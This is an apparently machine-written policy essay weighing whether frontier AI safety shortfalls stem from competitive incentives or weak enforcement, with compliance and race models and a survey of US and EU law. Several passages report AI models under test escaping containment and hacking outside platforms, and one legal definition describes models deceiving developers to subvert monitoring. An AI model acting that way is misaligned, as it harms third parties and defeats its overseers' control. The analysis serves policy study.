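# Whether AI safety shortfalls stem from developer incentives or from weak enforcement

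## What counts as a safety shortfall, and what the two explanations claim

Since 2023 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) have promised governments and the public that they will test those models before release, guard them against theft and hold them back if the risks are too high. Some developers have since broken promises, weakened their own safety rules or let systems under test reach outside networks. Observers disagree about why.

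According to the incentive explanation, developers cut safety mainly because they gain more by cutting it than by keeping it. A rival may release first, and investors and customers reward speed. According to the enforcement explanation, the temptation to cut safety is ordinary for a business, and developers give in to it mainly because hardly anyone detects or punishes violations. A government that accepts the incentive explanation will try to make safety less expensive or speed less profitable, while one that accepts the enforcement explanation will hire inspectors and raise fines.

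### The standards

A safety shortfall occurs when a developer fails to meet a safety standard that it has promised to follow or that the law requires. Identifying a shortfall therefore starts with knowing which standards exist.

- White House commitments, July 2023: seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.
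- Seoul commitments, May 2024: sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.
- Company safety frameworks, various dates: each is a developer's own document stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.
- EU AI Act, 2024: developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties on safety and security, which a code of practice spells out.
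- California's SB 53, September 2025: large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act, final version March 2026: large developers will have much the same duties from 1 January 2027, with less time to report an incident.

The wording of the two sets of promises comes from *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), both in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. More companies later signed each set. Eight joined the first within two months, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that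 published or updated their frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

The laws and the promises overlap heavily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine state bills, codes and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, found the same four requirements in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. CSIS also observed that the more demanding American bills failed, while the modest ones that matched what companies were already doing became law. As a result, a developer in California largely writes the standard it must meet, and so has some control over the cost of compliance.

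### Three kinds of shortfall

The clearest case is a broken voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that carries no legal penalty. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. People can disagree about whether a six-month delay breaks the promise, and no court will decide the question because the pledge had no legal force.

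A legal breach is different because somebody has the authority to settle it. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework can face a civil penalty, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A promise can therefore become a legal duty even if the company's conduct stays the same. For example, once the law applies, a developer that skips outside testing provided for in its framework commits a violation, when previously the omission would only have been embarrassing.

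Then there are harmful incidents in which something plainly went wrong, but nobody can point with confidence to the rule that the developer broke. Suppose that a model under test gets out of its enclosure and damages another company's servers. Nobody is hurt and the repairs cost $5 million. SB 53 obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident", and its definition has four branches:

- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or bodily injury;
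- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

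The broken servers do not fit the branches of the statute's definition that require injury. They might fit the branch on deception, but only if the model had deceived its developer and the episode materially raised catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute both conditions at length. The statute's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages only property. The incident might still breach the developer's own framework, if the framework contained a clear enough rule about containment. An incident of this sort is a shortfall only if some promise or rule covered it, and most of the argument is often about whether one did.

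Weakening a safety framework is hard to classify, because a developer that does it openly may break no rule. The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they publish the changes and their reasons, and SB 53 allows a developer to modify its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Once a developer has lowered its standard, it can no longer fall short of the old one, so counting only breaches will miss the decline. Removing the promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high would be different, because that promise is in the Seoul text itself.

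### When does a company comply?

A standard economic account of rule-breaking goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted as Becker (1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not in their motives.

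Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the punishment in money terms and p for the probability of conviction. The expected utility of the offence is then

p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where U turns money into satisfaction. If the offender does not mind risk either way, U is just the money itself and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. The offence pays when Y is greater than pf.

To apply this to a company with a safety standard to meet, put C, the cost of complying, in place of Y, because that is what the company saves by not complying. C includes engineers' time, evaluators' fees and any revenue that a delay loses. The punishment has two parts, a fine F and a loss of reputation L. A company that only counts costs will comply when

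C < p(F + L)

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) states the condition in this form for companies under India's data-protection law. The condition is simplified. For example, it uses the same probability for the fine and the loss of reputation, although a newspaper can expose a violation that no regulator acts on.

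Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer must allow six weeks of outside testing before it releases a model, and complying would cost it $20 million. If it skips the tests, it has a 10% chance of being caught and sanctioned, in which case it would pay a $10 million fine and lose $50 million of business. The expected penalty is 10% of $60 million, or $6 million, so the developer skips the tests and comes out $14 million ahead on average. The table shows the value at which each term, changed alone, would reverse the decision.

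| Term | Value in the example | Value needed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (C) | $20 million | below $6 million |
| Probability of being caught and sanctioned (p) | 10% | above 33% |
| Fine (F) | $10 million | above $150 million |
| Loss of reputation (L) | $50 million | above $190 million |

Now suppose that a rival is about to release a similar model, and that six weeks' delay would cost the developer $200 million. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would be only $60 million, so better inspection would not change the developer's decision unless somebody also raised the fine or lowered the cost of delay. More monitoring can work by itself only where C is smaller than F + L. Likewise, if p is zero, a fine of any size has no deterrent effect.

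### What each explanation claims

Someone who holds the incentive explanation thinks that frontier developers are in something like the $200 million case. C is very large because the race for customers and investment makes delay expensive, and plausible penalties are much smaller than C. The harm from an unsafe model also falls largely on outsiders, which economists call an externality, so the developer takes it into account only to the extent that it leads to a fine or lost business.

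On the enforcement explanation, C is a manageable business expense, and the problem is that the other side of the inequality is too small. For a voluntary commitment, F is zero by definition, so only p times L remains. For a legal breach, F is positive but may be small, or p may be small because the regulator depends on what the company chooses to report. An unclear incident lowers p further, since the regulator has to prove both what happened and that a rule covered it.

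Lawmakers have drawn on both explanations. California's SB 53 includes a legislative finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently under the voluntary system, which is a complaint about monitoring. In New York, a sponsor of the RAISE Act used the incentives explanation to support a law made up of disclosure duties and penalties, saying in a statement on the New York State Senate's website that the law leaves companies with no reason to skimp on precautions or "put profits over safety".

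The two explanations are easy to confuse because, in this model, a company commits a violation only when it has something to gain and the expected penalty is too small to stop it. The same is true of deliberate cost-cutting in any industry, so saying that both matter gives no guidance about what to do. It is more useful to ask whether an achievable change in the gain or in the expected penalty would change behaviour more.

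In the $20 million example, halving C removes $10 million from the cost of complying, doubling p adds $6 million to the expected penalty, and doubling the fine adds just $1 million. None of these is enough alone. Halving C and doubling p together would be enough, because complying would cost $10 million and the expected penalty would be $12 million. No pair that includes doubling the fine would be enough. The right policy may well be a combination, but some combinations are much better than others, and policymakers need to know the rough size of each term to tell which.

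The same reasoning produces opposite advice with different numbers. Becker pointed out that if offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of p, the probability of punishment, and the size of the punishment matters. Catching people is expensive and fines are cheap to collect, so the cheapest policy is to let p fall close to zero and make the punishment enormous. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude the reverse for India. Their illustrative figures are a compliance cost of 10 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), a maximum fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore. With these figures, a chance of about 3% that a data breach occurs and the authorities detect and punish it is enough to make companies comply, so they conclude that the weakness is the regulator's capacity to detect violations, not the size of the fine. Neither result carries over directly to frontier AI. Becker's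 requires fines that can rise without limit, which a statutory cap like California's $1 million per violation prevents. The Indian result assumes a maximum fine 25 times the cost of complying.

The terms are also not independent. Much of a developer's loss from six weeks of testing may come from falling behind rivals who do not test. If a regulator made all of them test for six weeks, that part of C would mostly disappear. Darapaneni and colleagues describe self-regulation as a game with two stable outcomes, one in which all firms govern well and one in which all govern badly because customers cannot tell the difference. They see the role of a statute as removing the bad outcome. If that is right about AI, a large C is not by itself evidence against the enforcement explanation, because uniform enforcement might reduce C. But enforcement would have to reach all the serious competitors, including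 those abroad.

### What the condition leaves out

A company in this model keeps a rule only when breaking it costs more than keeping it. Real companies differ somewhat, because some employees refuse to ship a model they think is dangerous, whatever the expected penalty, and people tend to follow rules more readily when they regard them as legitimate. Becker's account of offending includes a third variable alongside p and f, which covers everything else that affects the decision, including a person's willingness to break the law. He noted that an increase in "law-abidingness" would reduce offences even if punishments stayed the same. But he did not explain where law-abidingness comes from, and the short condition above leaves it out.

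This account also leaves out mistakes. A developer that misconfigures a test environment, or misreads a vague clause in its own framework, has not weighed C against anything. SB 53 makes this distinction in one place, where its ban on false or misleading statements about risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Finally, the condition treats the company as a single decision-maker, but a manager with their own interests usually decides whether to skip a test. That manager may earn a bonus for releasing on time and may have left by the time a regulator acts. If shareholders pay the fine three years later, the manager may still skip the test even when C is well below p(F + L) for the company.

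## The case that competition and profit are the cause

The incentive explanation rests on who bears the losses when a model does harm, and on the pressure from rivals. It does not assume that the people who run AI companies are greedy or careless. Some of the strongest testimony for it comes from people who wrote safety policy inside a frontier developer.

### Harm to outsiders

Bengio and colleagues treat weak investment in AI safety partly as a market failure, in which companies following their own interests leave society worse off than it could be. They argue that a company has less reason to prevent a harm if it is spread thinly over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Their example of harm to third parties is an AI system that lets users make intimate images of people who have not consented. The people in the images suffer psychological and social harm, and they may not be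 customers of the company that built the system.

Suppose that a safeguard would cost a developer $30 million and prevent $100 million of harm. If $90 million of that harm would fall on strangers who cannot show which model caused it, the developer avoids only $10 million in losses by installing the safeguard. Installing it would therefore leave the developer $20 million worse off, even though society would be $70 million better off. The developer would face this loss even if it had no rivals.

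In principle, courts could fix the problem by making developers compensate the strangers they harm. Victims can already sue under existing law, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. It is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with the company that built an application on the model, the business that deployed the application and the user. Outsiders also cannot see most of what a developer did to manage the risk. Better courts and disclosure rules would help with some of this, which supports the enforcement explanation. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so after a large enough catastrophe the victims would bear most of the loss whatever a court decided.

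Competition makes the problem worse, both between companies and between countries. Bengio and colleagues see countries facing the same trade-off between speed and safety, because governments increasingly regard AI as economically and strategically important and may hesitate to slow their own companies while others continue.

### A race between developers

The best-known formal version of this argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

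Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so safety slows the team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is large, teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

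In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and the winner's AI always works, so each team's expected payoff is 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its AI works in 90% of those cases, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team then does better by cutting too, and the first has reason to cut again. The cuts stop when both teams are at s = 0.5, because going down to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if neither had cut safety.

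The general formula comes from weighing a very small cut in safety, of size ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. On the other side, the team was going to win one time in n anyway (n is the number of teams), and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

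s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as teams join the race or grow more hostile, and rises as skill becomes more important.

Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk because they need to in order to compete. In the two-team example, a team with capability x chooses s = x/2. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses s = 0.3. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions.

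The table gives the probability of disaster that their formulas produce in four cases. Every row after the first changes one number from the first row.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
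| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to skimp on safety. Extra teams usually add risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams skimp in this case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

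Every team in this model counts disaster as the worst possible outcome and still cuts back on safety, so rivalry can cause safety shortfalls without any externality. A real developer that bears only part of the loss from a disaster would have reason to cut back further.

The percentages depend on strong assumptions. The model has a single prize and a single choice of safety level, whereas a real company that releases an AI system a month late can still sell it. The model also has no regulator. In the two-team example, the most a team can gain by cutting safety while its rival stays fully safe is about 0.044, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. A guaranteed penalty of 0.05 for any cut would therefore be enough to keep both teams at full safety. But 5% of the value of winning a race for an extremely powerful technology would be a large penalty, and the regulator would have to be able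 to detect every cut by every team. The model therefore shows why competitors would cut safety without enforcement, but not whether enforcement would work.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and explained the change largely by what its competitors might do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), removed the general promise to stop.

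Anthropic wrote that it had changed the policy because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version still promises a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in April as version 3.1, kept an appendix of commitments about competitors.

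Anthropic no longer promises to delay when it is in a close race against less careful rivals. This closely resembles the race model, in which a leader whose rivals know its position can be only as safe as its lead allows.

Senior staff made the same argument in public. Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

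These statements alone are weak evidence. Blaming competitors is convenient for any company that drops a promise, and Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives a more useful account because parts of it are uncomfortable for the company. The old policy required much stronger safeguards once a model could, for example, dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the business. He described "an enormous amount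 of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure and wanted to be rid of it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the new policy by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, identifies the same problem. It lists perverse incentives as the second justification for the change, after collective action. A company that must stop work when it finds a danger has a reason not to find one. A legal penalty that depended on a developer's own assessment would create the same incentive, so the problem is not confined to voluntary commitments.

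Anthropic's own record also fits the incentive explanation, which predicts that a company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so costs less. In May 2025 the company activated safeguards called ASL-3, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had been able to do this alone and at reasonable cost, and it promised to maintain or improve these protections. But it gave up its promise to hold back a model until far more expensive safeguards were in place.

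Cost may not be the only reason, however. Some of the safeguards may have been impossible at any price a company could pay. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. The company also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and tests that could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. The first reason Karnofsky gave was that the original policy had design flaws. He worried, for instance, that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

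People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that its text allowed for changes if other developers did not follow similar rules. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. If the commenter is right, Anthropic gained trust from the promise while it was easy to keep, and withdrew it before that changed.

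### Investors and rivals

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), which argued that only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Training a leading model takes so much money and computing power that investors and cloud providers have great leverage over the developer, and they need a return that justifies the expense. A company that begins with sincere concern about safety may still end up maximising profit, because otherwise it will lose the resources it needs. Hermle and Leicht wrote that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

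The cost figures support the first step of this argument. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and report that it has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The prediction was about half right. Anthropic did drop its central promise 19 months later, before the promise had forced it to stop anything. But "discarded" is too strong, since the company kept the cheaper safeguards and added a duty to publish regular reports on risk. "Easily" is doubtful because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year and expected people to be upset. There is no direct evidence that investors asked for the change. The people who wrote the policy talked about competitors, and investor pressure is an inference from the amounts of money involved.

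Karnofsky thought that AI competition in early 2026 created a worse incentive problem than the prisoner's dilemma many people describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the players would prefer joint restraint to a race, but nobody can trust the others. The two-team example above has that structure, because both teams would be better off at full safety. He believed that some companies close behind the leaders would see any pause by a competitor "as an opportunity rather than a warning". If those companies would rather race than pause together, they have no reason to join an agreement based on mutual benefit, and somebody would have to change what they stand to gain or compel them.

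Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". This conclusion fits the incentive explanation, because a company could not keep to the requirements by itself, but it also fits the enforcement explanation, because no authority imposed them on other companies.

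### Can markets reward safety?

One objection is that customers dislike unsafe products, so competition should push companies towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when this happens. In its model, one company provides a language model and several competing businesses build on it, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. A chatbot saves an agency money, but it may also damage the agency's reputation, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice.

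The companies make their decisions in order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. The provider bargains with each agency over a fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and the second term is the added cost of accidents caused by imperfect training. N is the effective amount of safety-training data. It combines the provider's data with the agency's own, and the agency's data counts for more because it is closer to the agency's actual work. The exponent β sets how quickly more data helps. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

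Tsoy found that competition between the agencies generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. It invests to win that business, even though part of its gain is its rivals' loss. Competition has the opposite effect here from the one in the race model, because an unsafe product quickly costs the seller money and a safer one wins business.

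The provider's safety spending reduces accidents for every agency, but the provider earns money from this only through fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit when they bargain. It may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for either the industry's profits or economic welfare in the market. Tsoy found much the same when he made the provider liable for accidents.

Frontier developers are often in the provider's position, so the result only partly supports the objection. It also suggests a cause besides competition. The provider in Tsoy's main model has no rivals, but it may still underinvest because it cannot collect the full value of what it does. If the same is true of frontier developers, slowing the race would leave part of the problem in place.

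The model also covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data. Tsoy excluded catastrophic risks. Accidents matter in the model because they cost the agencies money, so a harm to a stranger that nobody traces back to an agency would not affect its decision. Markets may therefore address the failures that customers notice reasonably well, but do little about the rare and severe ones that most promises in safety frameworks concern.

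### Companies that held back without a legal order

Incentives explain the events of August and September 2026 less well. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused training and shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. No legal order forced either company to do so. If competition were as irresistible as it is in the race model, we would expect both companies to have carried on.

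Seven months earlier, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow development on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The pauses do not flatly contradict him, because he was talking about slowdowns large enough to matter, and a company can stop some training for a while without losing much ground. But they show that developers will accept some commercial cost, and shelving a release costs more than delaying an experiment.

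Defenders of the incentive explanation reply that holding back can also be profitable. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple version of this idea. Safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company will spend on safety until another dollar there brings in no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. A company planning to sell shares to the public has a further reason for caution, since a scandal just before the sale could cost far more than a short delay.

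Suppose again that a delay costs $200 million, but that releasing the model brings a 50% chance of an incident that would destroy $1 billion of business. The expected loss from releasing it is $500 million, so the company should wait even if it doesn't care about anyone's safety.

If every gain and every fear counts as an incentive, this reply can explain any behaviour, so no behaviour could be evidence against it. It can explain an early release as an attempt to make a profit and a delay as an attempt to protect one. A lawsuit is also a form of enforcement. If OpenAI paused because it feared being sued, an expected penalty changed its behaviour, as the enforcement explanation predicts.

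A narrower version of this argument, which evidence could refute, is that shortfalls become more common as delay becomes more expensive, even when the chance and size of any penalty stay the same. If so, we would expect developers to keep the promises that cost them little and abandon the expensive ones, as Anthropic did. We would also expect them to be more careful when they are well ahead, and to tend to end a pause when a competitor releases something better, whether or not they have fixed the problem that led to the pause.

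The clearest evidence against this version would be a developer that shelves a profitable model because of a fault no outsider knows about, while a competitor is close behind, and keeps it shelved after the competitor releases its own. The pauses of 2026 are weaker evidence. Incidents with AI agents had already attracted public attention that year, so a company could have paused out of concern for safety or only for its reputation.

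## The case that weak monitoring and small penalties are the cause

Most companies could make more money by spending less on safety. A drug maker, for example, loses sales every month that a clinical trial delays a new medicine. It runs the trial anyway because regulators will not let it sell the drug without one. On the enforcement explanation, AI developers face much the same commercial pressure, but hardly anyone checks what they do.

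EU rules required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce serious risks from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security testing. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar admission the same month about three outside organisations. The timing fits the enforcement explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the companies were also competing hard at the time.

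Stronger evidence comes from the regulator. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that companies had been filing the incident reports the Act requires. But the Commission had no overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that her officials had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The Commission would therefore have trouble noticing an incident that a company left out. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their AI agents are doing, in which case even an honest company will report too little.

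### Who can check what

By December 2026 three laws gave public officials some power over frontier developers' safety practices, or were about to.

| Law | Who enforces it | From | What the enforcer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2026 | documents on request, and the model itself if they are not enough |
| California's SB 53 | the state's Attorney General | January 2026 | published frameworks, incident reports, complaints from employees |
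| New York's RAISE Act | the state's Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | published safety measures, incident reports |

The European powers are by far the strongest. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, or its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code and help from independent experts. It can then require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. Since 10 August 2026, an implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has governed these evaluations and any proceedings over fines.

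The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists both violations under the same 3% maximum.

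The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussion fails. This may be the quickest way to fix an honest mistake, but a developer that expects a conversation before any fine has less to fear from a first violation.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but might struggle to inspect the test environment beforehand.

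The AI Office is also short of people. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a report by Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The experts only advise, however, and the work is getting harder. Virkkunen said in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* that the models had become so advanced that evaluating them took rare expertise and a lot of time.

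California relies more heavily on what developers choose to disclose. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. These reports are exempt from public records laws, according to Kumayama, Levi and colleagues in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. The state must instead publish an annual summary without company names, starting from 1 January 2027 according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Employees who assess or manage risks have legal protection if they report a violation or a serious danger.

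Amendments weakened the law while it was still a bill. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The last two changes made the state less likely to learn of problems. A separate analysis for the Legislature says the penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so it can be less than $1 million.

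New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. The unit will lead enforcement of the Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations, and James's office has encouraged AI workers to come forward with complaints. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that the unit also covers scams, data privacy and chatbots that children use, so it will have to divide its attention between these and frontier developers.

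### The first European requests

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. On 26 August 2026, Borak (2026) reported the first formal requests for information in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, although a law firm's commentary on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Virkkunen, about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety, and about twenty were asked about copyright and training data.

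The safety questions covered much of what an inspector would want to know. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarised an interview in which Virkkunen described them. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

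The companies replied, and in November the AI Office was still analysing the answers. By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened them, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Any fine is probably some way off. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, whose main duties for large online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though the team enforcing that law had more staff than the AI Office and long experience of competition cases.

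Virkkunen blames competition as well as weak monitoring. In an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said that global competition was tough and that companies under pressure might release products they had not tested enough. Her remedy is to enforce the Act, so she seems to think that competition tempts developers to do this and that enforcement can stop them.

### How large a fine would have to be

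Under the first section's condition, a company complies when the cost, C, is less than the expected penalty, p(F + L). We can now apply that condition to the real maximum fines. Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion a year and gains $400 million by skipping a safeguard. Both numbers are invented, as is the $800 million of lost business in two rows of the table.

| What the developer loses if it is caught | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
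|---|---|---|
| One California fine at the maximum | $1 million | even certainty is not enough |
| 100 such fines | $100 million | even certainty is not enough |
| One such fine and $800 million of lost business | $801 million | about 50% |
| A European fine of 0.5% of turnover | $200 million | even certainty is not enough |
| A European fine at the 3% maximum | $1.2 billion | 33% |
| The European maximum and $800 million of lost business | $2 billion | 20% |

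With these numbers, better monitoring in California would not make a single fine a deterrent, because the fine is only 1/400 of the gain. Restoring the original $10 million fine would not change that. In Europe, the maximum fine is three times the gain, so it deters violations if the Commission catches more than one in three. The weak point in Europe is therefore detection, as the enforcement explanation claims.

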